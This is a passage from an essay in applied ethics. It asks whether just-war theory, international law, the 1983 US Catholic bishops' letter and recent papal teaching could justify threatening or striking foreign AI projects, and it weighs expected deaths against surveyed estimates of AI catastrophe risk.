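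Under traditional just-war theory, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers, even if the enemy's cause is just, but may not intentionally attack noncombatants. Walzer made a limited exception for munitions workers, who he thought could be attacked, but only in their factories. He distinguished these workers, who make what soldiers need to fight, from people who make what soldiers need to live, such as food.

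An engineer who trains a system for the Chinese armed forces is something like a munitions worker, but an engineer at a medical company is not, even if her system is more dangerous. The data centre's cooks and receptionists are noncombatants in either case, and so are the people who run the local power station, since they also supply the rest of the city. On this view, the president might sometimes be entitled to bomb a building with engineers inside it, but she could never send assassins to their homes. Governments do sometimes kill scientists at home, as Israel did with several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

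McMahan came to reject the traditional line between soldiers and civilians. In *Killing in War* (2009) he argues that a person becomes liable to attack, meaning that attacking him would not wrong him, by being responsible for an unjust threat. Soldiers who fight justly are therefore not liable, while a civilian may be. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, an American firm with large estates in Guatemala, who helped persuade the US government to organise a coup there in 1954. He thinks they would have been legitimate targets if killing them would have prevented the coup.

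This matters for AI because McMahan thinks a person can be liable without being malicious. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk to others. McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence if nothing else will work. Many people find this harsh, but an engineer who continues with a project she believes has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone has much less excuse than the driver.

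On McMahan's view, senior engineers, company directors and the officials who approved the project could be liable to attack if their work actually posed an unjust threat. Cooks and power-station staff also contribute, but they may know nothing about the danger, and their responsibility is probably too slight to justify killing them. Killing an engineer must also help to stop the threat. It would achieve nothing if her colleagues could replace her within a week, and it would be punishment rather than defence if the system was already finished.

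On this view, if the United States were running an equally dangerous project, its engineers would be just as liable as the Chinese ones. Likewise, American pilots who bombed a harmless data centre would pose an unjust threat, and its guards could rightly shoot them down.

The view does not support destroying the city. Some residents might have paid taxes that funded the project or used the company's earlier products, but that is far too little to make them liable to be killed. The city's children are not responsible at all. McMahan also thinks the law should go on protecting civilians, partly because governments at war always believe that their own cause is just. If a president could attack anyone she considered responsible for a dangerous technology, many people would soon become targets.

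### Imminent attacks and distant dangers

Even a strike that killed nobody would need a just cause. The usual one is self-defence, which most just-war writers extend to pre-emption, or striking an enemy who is about to attack. They are much more suspicious of prevention, or using force against a danger that may arise later, because governments can nearly always imagine a rival becoming dangerous.

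Walzer thought a state could strike before an attack was imminent if its enemy plainly intended to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. A company close to completing a dangerous system might meet the conditions about preparation and waiting, but it may not intend to injure anyone.

A defender of the strike could reasonably answer that intent matters less with AI, because an uncontrolled system could kill people whatever its builders wanted. But the president would then need strong evidence about the system itself, since she could not cite a hostile plan.

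The requirement of imminence also conflicts with MIRI's advice to act while a rival is still making or gathering chips. A warehouse full of chips is a distant danger, so bombing it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A strike a few days before the end of training could more plausibly be called pre-emptive, but it might come too late. Israel faced a similar problem when it bombed the Osirak reactor, a raid Yudkowsky cites as a precedent for an airstrike. It attacked before the reactor was operating, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

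### Are the people under threat already hostages?

Now suppose that the president threatens the city, China gives way and nobody dies. The residents may still have a complaint.

The American theologian Paul Ramsey, in *The Just War* (1968), imagined a holiday weekend in which no one died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper and drove with great care. Ramsey thought it would be wrong to regulate traffic this way even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives merely as a means of restraining drivers.

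Walzer thought the comparison was misleading because a baby tied to a bumper is a captive and in obvious danger, unlike people living under nuclear deterrence. He thought they found the policy easy to live with, even though it was frightening, because it did not injure or confine them. They could go to work, raise children and mostly forget about the missiles. He still considered the threat immoral because it commits a government to murder in some circumstances, and he excused it only as a response to what he called a supreme emergency.

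In *Nuclear Deterrence: Hostage Holding and Consequences* (1985), Steven Lee gave a different account of why such threats are wrong. He argued that nuclear deterrence holds the enemy's population hostage. Criminal law threatens the person whose behaviour it is meant to control, but a hostage-taker controls one person by threatening another, who is innocent and has not agreed to the risk. The hostage need not be confined. If a man secretly wires a bomb to a child's bed and tells her father to pay, he has wronged the child even if she sleeps soundly and the father pays.

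Lee seems right about this, and Walzer's reply is even weaker in the AI case. Cold War deterrence was easy to ignore because it was vague and permanent. An American threat to attack one named city if a particular company finished its work would be much harder to ignore. It would harm residents before anyone fired a missile, because parents would take their children away and people who could not afford to leave would be left waiting for news from the data centre.

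Ramsey's example also resembles AI development more closely than it resembles the Cold War, because the drivers do not want to kill anyone. They are reckless, as a company would be if it trained a dangerous system in the belief that nothing would go wrong. The president's case is stronger in one respect, because an AI catastrophe would kill the residents anyway. It is as if the babies were already lying in the road and tying them to the bumpers gave them their best chance of survival. The threat is therefore less cruel to the residents, but they still have not agreed to it, and it is their best chance only if the president is right about the danger.

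A bluff is harder to assess. If the president secretly intends never to attack the city, she exposes its residents to much less risk, though China might believe the threat and strike first. She still frightens the residents and uses them to put pressure on their government. A man who points an unloaded gun at a child to coerce her father wrongs the child if she is terrified. If she never finds out, he seems to wrong mainly her father.

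The hostage objection may also apply to a threat against the data centre. According to Lackey, Ramsey denounced threats against cities in 1961 but applauded threats against military forces in 1968. Ramsey came to think that even a lawful attack on an enemy's forces would kill civilians, and that the prospect of those deaths would deter the enemy. Since the attacker would not intend the deaths, he thought a state could rely on them without doing wrong. Walzer objected that planners are responsible for deaths their strategy depends on.

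The president could likewise say that her nuclear warhead was aimed only at the machines, while counting on the 150,000 deaths nearby to frighten Beijing. One test is whether she would still choose the nuclear warhead if everyone nearby had moved away. If she would then be content with cruise missiles, she was using the residents as hostages. A sincere threat to fire cruise missiles at night would pass this test because the loss of the machines would be enough to deter Beijing, even though the strike would put some people at risk.

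### The law on threats

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action the Security Council has authorised. Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto authorisation. A threat to bomb the Chinese data centre would therefore probably be illegal even if the bombs were conventional and would kill nobody. A treaty banning superintelligence would not by itself give its members the right to bomb countries that refused to join.

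In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that it is illegal to threaten a use of force that would itself be illegal, and it applied the same reasoning to attacks that would break the law of armed conflict. This rule resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but it concerns threats rather than intentions, so it covers bluffs. McMahan rejected a moral rule of this kind, but there is a good reason to have one in law. Other governments cannot tell whether a threat is sincere, and they may start a war because they believe it.

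The Court said that whether a policy of nuclear deterrence is an illegal threat depends on what use the state has in mind. It could not decide whether a state could lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on their president's casting vote. An American government might claim that a rival's superintelligence created such a circumstance. But the Court did not give permission even in that case, and it said that states must never make civilians the object of attack. This would rule out destroying the city, though an advisory opinion is not binding.

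Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, bans threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The president could argue that her primary purpose was to influence the Chinese government, but that is a poor excuse if she planned to do so by terrifying the residents. The protocol mainly governs conduct during armed conflicts, however, so it might not cover a threat made in peacetime. The United States is also not a party to the protocol.

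The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, is much clearer. It forbids its members to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in any circumstances, which would cover the nuclear threats against both the city and the data centre. More than seventy countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

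## The US Catholic bishops' letter of 1983

The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops published *The Challenge of Peace* on 3 May 1983. The bishops had consulted officials who ran American nuclear strategy and people who had spent their lives protesting against it. In paragraph 137 they asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do or possess what it may never use. They concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear deterrent for the time being, but could not intend to kill innocent people with it.

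The bishops warned that their statements did not all have the same authority. Some restated principles that the bishops considered binding on everyone, such as the immunity of noncombatants. Others applied those principles to disputed facts, and Catholics could disagree with these in good conscience. The bishops cited their view on the first use of nuclear weapons as an example of the second kind.

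### What the bishops ruled out

In paragraph 147 the bishops wrote that nobody may ever use nuclear weapons to destroy population centres or other mainly civilian targets. They quoted the Second Vatican Council, the worldwide meeting of Catholic bishops in the 1960s, which had called the destruction of whole cities a crime against God and man.

Paragraph 148 extends the ban to retaliation, even after an enemy has destroyed American cities. The bishops said that the people who would die are "in no way responsible for reckless actions of their government". They added that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants, so the ban applies to missile crews as well as presidents.

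In paragraph 150 the bishops said they could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", and that a country had to resist a non-nuclear attack by non-nuclear means. This contradicted the policy of NATO, which expected to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control, so that both sides would fire more weapons at a wider range of targets. The bishops urged NATO to give up first use, but allowed it time to build up its conventional defences.

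The bishops were almost as sceptical about a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, though they did not quite rule it out. Their spokesman, J. Bryan Hehir, said their position on the use of nuclear weapons left "a centimeter of ambiguity".

In paragraph 178, the bishops held that it is wrong to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterring nuclear war. This applies the Wrongful Intentions Principle to deterrence. In their summary, they said that Catholics must refuse to intend evil even to save their own lives or the lives of those they love.

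American officials had assured the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. In paragraphs 180 to 182 the bishops replied that this assurance was not enough. They had learned that the American war plan included 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Officials conceded that a large exchange limited to military targets might kill almost as many people as direct attacks on cities. The bishops thought such strikes could be disproportionate even if nobody intended the civilian deaths. Later in the letter they called it perverse to justify using a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people who happened to live near a military target.

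### Why they still accepted deterrence

In paragraph 186, the bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They relied on Pope John Paul II's June 1982 message to the United Nations. He said that in current conditions deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards progressive disarmament and not an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, because it always carried a real danger of explosion.

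The bishops understood the pope to be weighing the danger of nuclear war against the danger that nations, especially small ones, might lose their independence if one side became dominant. The bishops did not ask the United States to disarm alone.

In paragraph 188 they set out three criteria for an acceptable deterrent:

1. It exists only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so a state may not plan to fight a long nuclear war or to win one.
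2. It is no larger than it needs to be in order to deter, and the state does not seek nuclear superiority.
3. It serves as a step towards disarmament, and the state judges every new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops did not think existing policy fully met these criteria. They opposed weapons that seemed useful mainly for a first strike, and plans that blurred the line between nuclear and conventional war. They also acknowledged that many American bishops strongly wanted the letter to challenge deterrence itself.

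### The charge of inconsistency

Lackey complained of "a certain inconsistency" between the bishops' denunciation of most uses of nuclear weapons and their endorsement of deterrence. McGray (1985), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, restated the charge as four claims that the bishops seemed to accept:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the way that American policy threatens.
2. If it would be wrong to use them in that way, it is wrong to intend to.
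3. If it is permissible to maintain the deterrent, it is permissible to intend to use the weapons.
4. It is permissible to maintain some form of the deterrent.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the intention is wrong, while claims 3 and 4 imply that it is permissible. At least one of the four must therefore be false.

The philosopher George Sher thought the bishops could accept deterrence only by giving up claim 2, the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Supporters of deterrence also objected. The columnist Charles Krauthammer accused the bishops of accepting deterrence while opposing "what it takes to make deterrence work".

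The political theorist Susan Moller Okin (1984) argued in *Taking the Bishops Seriously* that the bishops' acceptance of deterrence did not follow from their own premises and evidence. Even if it did, she wrote, it would not apply to actual American policy, and nobody was seriously trying to meet the bishops' conditions. She concluded that anyone who took their principles seriously had to become a nuclear conscientious objector.

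Okin also describes a dispute over the letter's early drafts, which treated deterrence as an evil one could tolerate for the sake of a good end. Some critics warned that this would set a dangerous precedent for Catholic ethics. The bishops dropped the argument from the final version but still accepted deterrence, so they had less to say about why it was acceptable.

The hardest objection for the bishops to answer came from Germain Grisez, who had argued a year before the letter appeared that one may not tolerate one's own wrongdoing. He shared their belief that one may not intend to kill the innocent, and he was already willing to accept Soviet domination as a consequence of upholding it.

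### Deterrence without the intention

The philosopher James Sterba proposed a simple solution: a state could threaten only a limited strike on military forces, since the bishops did not condemn every possible use of nuclear weapons. McGray thinks this misreads them. They accepted a variant of the existing policy and never asked the United States to retarget every weapon whose use would be disproportionate, a change he says would have undermined most of its deterrent.

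McGray instead rejects claim 3. He argues that a state can keep its weapons ready while intending only the few uses that would be permissible, such as a strike on a remote Siberian base. Its enemies would still be afraid to attack because they could not know what its leaders would do under the pressure of a nuclear attack. He quotes the Jesuit scholar John Langan, who observed that a government has to allow that its adversary may act immorally, whatever the adversary has declared.

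The leaders might still retaliate wrongfully if an attack comes. McGray calls this a proximate occasion of sin, the Catholic term for a situation that puts a person in serious danger of doing wrong. He thinks the doctrine of double effect can justify staying in such a situation for a while, because the state intends to prevent an attack, the danger of wrongful retaliation is a side effect, and disarming alone would be dangerous too. He imagines two enemies holding guns on each other in a small room full of children. If one lowers his gun, he and the children near him will almost certainly die. If both keep their guns raised, somebody will eventually fire. In his example, the only sensible course is to arrange for both to disarm at the same time.

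This makes the bishops' principles consistent, but it probably doesn't describe the deterrent they accepted. McGray concedes that abandoning the conditional intention might significantly change American policy. Officials had told the bishops that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary, which sounds much like a conditional intention. Kenny would add that the missile crews still had to be willing to fire. The critics therefore seem right about American policy as it was, though the bishops could consistently have accepted a more hesitant one. That hesitancy, like the indecision of McMahan's Incertia, would have made an attack more likely.

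### Applying the letter to AI

The bishops did not discuss AI, so applying their letter to it requires inference. The letter seems to rule out a nuclear threat against AI development on several independent grounds.

A president who threatened to destroy Shanghai because China had completed a superintelligence would violate the ban on attacking populations. If she meant it, she would also have the intention that the bishops condemned in paragraph 178. Their remarks on the reckless actions of governments fit this case well, since the residents of Shanghai would be dying for a gamble that their government had taken or allowed. The bishops regarded noncombatant immunity as binding, so she could not defend her threat by citing the good it might do.

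She might instead threaten to strike an isolated data centre with a single nuclear warhead. The strike might satisfy the rules of discrimination and proportionality, but it would still be a first use of nuclear weapons. Even if building superintelligence counted as an attack on other countries, it would be a non-nuclear attack, which the bishops said a state must resist by non-nuclear means.

The ban on first use is easier to dispute, because it rests on a judgement about the danger of escalation. A defender of the strike could argue that one explosion at a remote site would be less likely to escalate than a battle in central Europe. The bishops put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that nuclear war can stay limited, and that burden would be hard to meet if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power. But they were comparing the danger of escalation with the danger of losing a conventional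 war. Someone who expected AI to cause human extinction could accept all their principles and still weigh the risks differently.

A nuclear threat over AI would also give the deterrent a new purpose. In paragraph 185 the bishops said they did not want to encourage anyone to extend deterrence beyond preventing nuclear use, with an exception in one phrase discussed below. The threat would also conflict with their third criterion, because governments that relied on nuclear weapons to prevent superintelligence would have a reason to keep them for as long as anyone might be able to build it.

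McGray's defence of the bishops would not help the president much, because it excuses a state that was already in a dangerous standoff and could not safely leave it, while she would be creating a new one. His hesitant deterrent also works because everyone already fears that a nuclear attack will bring a nuclear reply. Nobody would expect a nuclear reply to a computer project unless she announced the threat.

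The bishops' remarks about balance give her some support if she fears a rival's domination through AI. In paragraph 174 they said that a balance of forces could protect the independence of nations by preventing either side from achieving superiority. She could claim to be preserving that balance. But their criteria for an acceptable deterrent did not include stopping a rival from becoming powerful by non-nuclear means. They also rejected their own country's pursuit of nuclear superiority. By the same reasoning, they might well have objected to an American government that threatened China while trying to win the AI race itself.

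Okin observes that Kavka justifies a deterrent intention only if it is probably necessary, and argues that nobody can claim this without having seriously tried the alternatives. She thought the main alternative was a sustained effort at bilateral nuclear disarmament. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement to stop building more dangerous systems, so a president who had never offered China such an agreement could not say that only a threat would work.

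The bishops did not forbid conventional weapons, and they accepted that a nation may defend itself against unjust aggression. But they held that offensive war is never justifiable. An alliance that bombed a Russian data centre with conventional weapons would have to show that it was defending itself, even though Russia had not attacked anyone. It would also have to take seriously the bishops' warning that a conventional conflict could trigger a nuclear one.

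### The possible exception in paragraph 185

At the end of paragraph 185, the bishops allowed that deterrence may aim to stop nuclear attacks and any other action that "could lead directly to a nuclear exchange". This might help the president, because if building superintelligence is such an action, a state could perhaps use its nuclear deterrent to discourage it.

The bishops gave no examples. They were probably thinking of something like a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because they had already noted that a large conventional war could become nuclear through accident or miscalculation.

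Some AI projects might come close to this, for example if a state were about to let an unreliable AI system launch its missiles without human approval. Few things could lead more directly to a nuclear exchange, and the bishops were already worried about computer errors and automatic launch on warning. But a rival could demand that the state keep AI away from its missiles without demanding that it give up superintelligence.

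An AI system that could locate a rival's missile submarines would also be dangerous, since the rival might fire its missiles before it lost them. It is less clear that this would lead "directly" to a nuclear exchange, because the rival would first have to decide to fire. The argument would cover only systems with that kind of military use, so it would exclude a medical company's project, no matter how likely the company was to lose control of it.

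The danger people fear most from such a project is human extinction, which need not involve nuclear weapons. An uncontrolled system might kill everyone with an engineered disease. The bishops were trying to keep nuclear threats to a minimum, and one way to do that is to forbid them for every purpose except preventing nuclear war, even though it may seem strange that a state could not then use them to prevent something worse.

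It would be circular for the president to argue that China's project could lead directly to a nuclear exchange because she would respond to it with nuclear weapons. If this argument worked, any government could bring any act under the exception by threatening a nuclear response to it, and the limit in paragraph 185 would exclude nothing.

The phrase fits attacking a data centre better than building one. An airstrike on a nuclear power's territory could quite directly start a nuclear war. A nuclear-armed state that was building a data centre and wanted to deter such a strike could therefore cite paragraph 185 more justifiably than the state planning the strike.

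Even if the exception covered superintelligence, it would only widen the list of things a state may try to deter. The bans on attacking populations, on first use and on intending to kill the innocent would remain. The exception is also missing from the first criterion in paragraph 188, where the bishops supposed that deterrence "exists only to prevent the use of nuclear weapons by others".

### What later popes have said

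The bishops meant their acceptance of deterrence to be temporary. In November 2017, at a Vatican conference on disarmament, Pope Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession. In Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral. One of his reasons in 2017 was the risk of accidental detonation, which is closer to McMahan's concern about risk than to the Wrongful Intentions Principle. His view avoids the inconsistency in the bishops' position because it rejects the claim that a state may maintain a deterrent.

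Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, calls the bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence "lower-level Catholic teaching, now outdated". Love, a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, points out that an encyclical, a formal letter from the pope, ranks above a letter from one country's bishops. She reads Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* as holding that possessing nuclear weapons and relying on deterrence are both immoral. Her argument affects only what the bishops permitted, because their ban on destroying cities came from the Second Vatican Council, whose constitutions she places above encyclicals. A Catholic president would therefore find it even harder to justify a nuclear threat over AI today than in 1983.

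Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has continued Francis's criticism of deterrence. In a peace message that the Holy See Press Office (2025) released that December, he wrote that nuclear deterrence reflects "the irrationality of relations between nations". Cardinal Michael Czerny, commenting on the message, called fear the fundamental obstacle to disarmament. Leo also condemned leaders who leave decisions about life and death to machines, according to Vanguard's *Pope warns over use of AI in the military* (2025), a criticism that would apply to automatic retaliation by a machine.

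Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Much of it concerns AI, which he says the world must "disarm". Love explains that he means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. Leo also rejects the belief that security depends on nuclear deterrence. In July the Vatican hosted a summit on AI and nuclear disarmament at Castel Gandolfo. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) links the summit to the encyclical.

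Pope Leo does take the dangers of AI seriously. In September he told reporters that experts' warnings were not "fake news" (IBTimes UK, *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide*, 2026) and added that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). A month later he wrote that people must reject some applications of AI when necessary. He said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). A supporter of Yudkowsky's moratorium could agree with all of this.

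They would probably disagree about enforcement. Leo wants governments to negotiate a shared international framework for military AI. On 2 December 2026 he urged Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. He does not appear to have discussed using force to stop an AI project, but Love says he regards preventive attacks as unjust because they do not meet the strict conditions of self-defence. This view would rule out bombing a warehouse full of chips, even with conventional weapons.

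## Could preventing an AI catastrophe justify the threat?

The bishops held that nobody may intend to kill the innocent, even to save the people they love. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody on Earth may find that impossible to accept. Their case for threatening nuclear retaliation has four premises:

1. Human extinction would be worse than a nuclear war.
2. The threat would make extinction less likely.
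3. Moral prohibitions give way when enough is at stake.
4. Nothing milder would do.

They conclude that a state may threaten to destroy a city if the threat helps to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, described an early version of this reasoning in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expected humanity to split later this century between "Cosmists", who wanted to build godlike machines called "artilects", and "Terrans", who opposed them. The Terrans would fear that an artilect might care as little for humans as humans do for mosquitoes. They would decide that killing the Cosmists was the lesser evil, and they would have to attack before the Cosmists grew too strong. De Garis predicted this war but did not recommend it, and he sympathized mostly with the Cosmists. But he also predicted that the war would kill billions of people, which would make it almost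 as bad as the disaster the Terrans wanted to prevent.

### How bad would a nuclear war be?

Extinction would be worse than a war with survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. It cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. About 360 million would die in the explosions, and the rest would starve because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. The review also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less smoke and a milder outcome.

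The US National Academies report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concluded that each step from the explosions to the famine adds uncertainty. It also judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027. For now, 5 billion deaths is a serious but high estimate, especially for a war with China, which has far fewer warheads than Russia.

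Even so, the president is choosing whether to make the threat, and either choice could lead to extinction or nuclear war. If she threatens China, it may go ahead with AI development anyway, and the world could then suffer a nuclear war followed by an AI catastrophe.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion. The other numbers in this example are invented. China will complete a superintelligence with probability 0.8 if the president says nothing, and 0.4 if she threatens Shanghai. If China defies her, she retaliates with probability 0.5, which starts a full nuclear war but comes too late to stop the system. If China complies, the tension still causes an accidental war with probability 0.02. Let p be the probability that the completed system would be catastrophic.

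If she says nothing, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 8p, or 6.4p billion.

If she makes the threat and China defies her, she may or may not retaliate. Without retaliation, 8p billion people die on average. With it, 5 billion die in the war and the remaining 3 billion also die if the system is catastrophic, which gives 5 + 3p billion. The average of these two figures is 2.5 + 5.5p. Accidental war after China complies adds 0.6 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.06 billion. The expected number of deaths with the threat, in billions, is therefore:

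0.4(2.5 + 5.5p) + 0.06 = 1.06 + 2.2p

This is lower than 6.4p only if p is more than about 25 per cent.

| Chance that the completed system is catastrophic (p) | Expected deaths without the threat | Expected deaths with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 billion | 1.17 billion |
| 10% | 0.64 billion | 1.28 billion |
| 25% | 1.60 billion | 1.61 billion |
| 50% | 3.20 billion | 2.16 billion |
| 95% | 6.08 billion | 3.15 billion |

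The answer depends heavily on how well the threat works. If it lowers the chance that China goes ahead only to 0.7, p must be more than about 70 per cent for the threat to save lives. The answer also depends on how many people the smoke from a nuclear war would kill. If the war killed only the 360 million people caught in the explosions, the threat in the original example would save lives whenever p was above about 2 per cent.

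The example also assumes that nobody else would build a superintelligence if China stopped. If there were an even chance that another country, perhaps the United States, would then complete an equally dangerous system, the president's threat would achieve less, and p would have to be more than about 40 per cent.

The 0.02 for accidental war is not negligible. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on how to feed people after such disasters, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. A threat that raised that yearly risk from 1 to 1.1 per cent would add about 2 per cent over twenty years.

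Most of the expected harm comes from retaliation. If the president could bluff and get the same result, the threat would save lives whenever p was above about 2 per cent. But in the example, the chance that she fires is 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five. Kavka's assumption about enormous harm allows only a small risk of deliberately killing the innocent, so he could not approve of this threat even if it saved lives on average.

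### What do experts think the risk is?

The most widely cited figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. When a public audience at Harvard answered a similar question, the mean was about 50 per cent, though people who attend an event on the subject are probably more worried than most.

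Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways and got similar answers, with medians of 5 per cent for three wordings and 10 per cent for the other. This shows that the exact wording made little difference, but it does not address the worry that researchers like Dietterich stayed away.

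The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures, from a survey of experts in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. Extinction must be less likely, since most catastrophes on this scale would leave survivors.

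Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's is above 95 per cent and Hendrycks's above 80 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's condition leaves open the possibility that regulation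 would make a nuclear threat unnecessary.

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe are often estimating different things. Some mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of control, but even a much milder definition can produce alarming numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Because a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, those numbers could not justify a nuclear threat against Shanghai.

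Most of the estimates also give the overall risk from AI, whereas p is the chance that a completed superintelligence would be catastrophic. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction from AI, and an even chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, should put p nearer 10 per cent, which is still well below the 25 per cent in the example. At 10 per cent, the president's threat would have to lower the chance that China went ahead from 80 per cent to about 18 per cent before it saved any lives on average.

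Experts may disagree partly because they picture AI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that they fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Many had never heard of basic ideas in AI safety, which is a reason not to treat the sceptics' low figures as settled, but it doesn't justify adopting Yudkowsky's figure. A president who used his figure would be risking millions of lives on a number that most of the surveyed researchers reject.

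### Should future generations count?

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because the survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, and their descendants might live for hundreds of millions of years.

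If he was right, the example gives a very different result. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, each counting as much as a life lost now. The threat would then be worth making if p was above about 0.3 per cent. Even if the threat reduced the chance that China went ahead only to 70 per cent, p would have to be above only about 2 per cent.

Some philosophers deny that failing to create people harms anyone, since people who never exist cannot miss their lives. Kavka's assumption may not apply to these people either, because it covers only harms to be avoided, and a long future full of happy people looks more like a benefit.

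This kind of argument is also suspect in general, because a government could use it to justify almost any atrocity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion future lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. A government could claim that an atrocity cut the risk by that much, and nobody could prove otherwise. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that he calculates he should accept.

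A defender of the threat can rightly reply that a 5 or 10 per cent risk of extinction is not tiny. But the case for the threat depends on how much it would reduce that risk, and that reduction might be tiny or zero.

Counting future generations also makes nuclear war look worse, if there is any chance that it would end humanity. Suppose the future is so large that deaths today hardly affect the total. In the original example, the threat then lowers the overall risk of extinction if p is more than about half the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. If the threat only lowers the chance that China goes ahead to 0.7, p must be more than about three and a half times the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. Someone who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely to end humanity could still favour the threat, but they would be relying on two small probabilities that nobody knows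 how to measure.

### When do prohibitions give way?

These calculations treat all deaths alike, whether the president causes them or fails to prevent them. Many people think that deliberate killing is worse than failing to prevent deaths, but also that no prohibition should be upheld if the world would end as a result.

Threshold deontology combines these two beliefs by holding that moral prohibitions bind until the harm of keeping them becomes great enough. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, but perhaps she may if it would save a million people. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a view of this kind in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). He denied that one should allow a nuclear war rather than kill or torture one innocent person.

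Another legal philosopher, Larry Alexander, objected that any threshold would be arbitrary. If it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save 999 people, it is odd that it should be right to do so to save 1,000. Moore compared this to asking how many stones make a heap. People can tell a heap from a few stones without knowing the exact cutoff, and extinction would be far above any sensible threshold.

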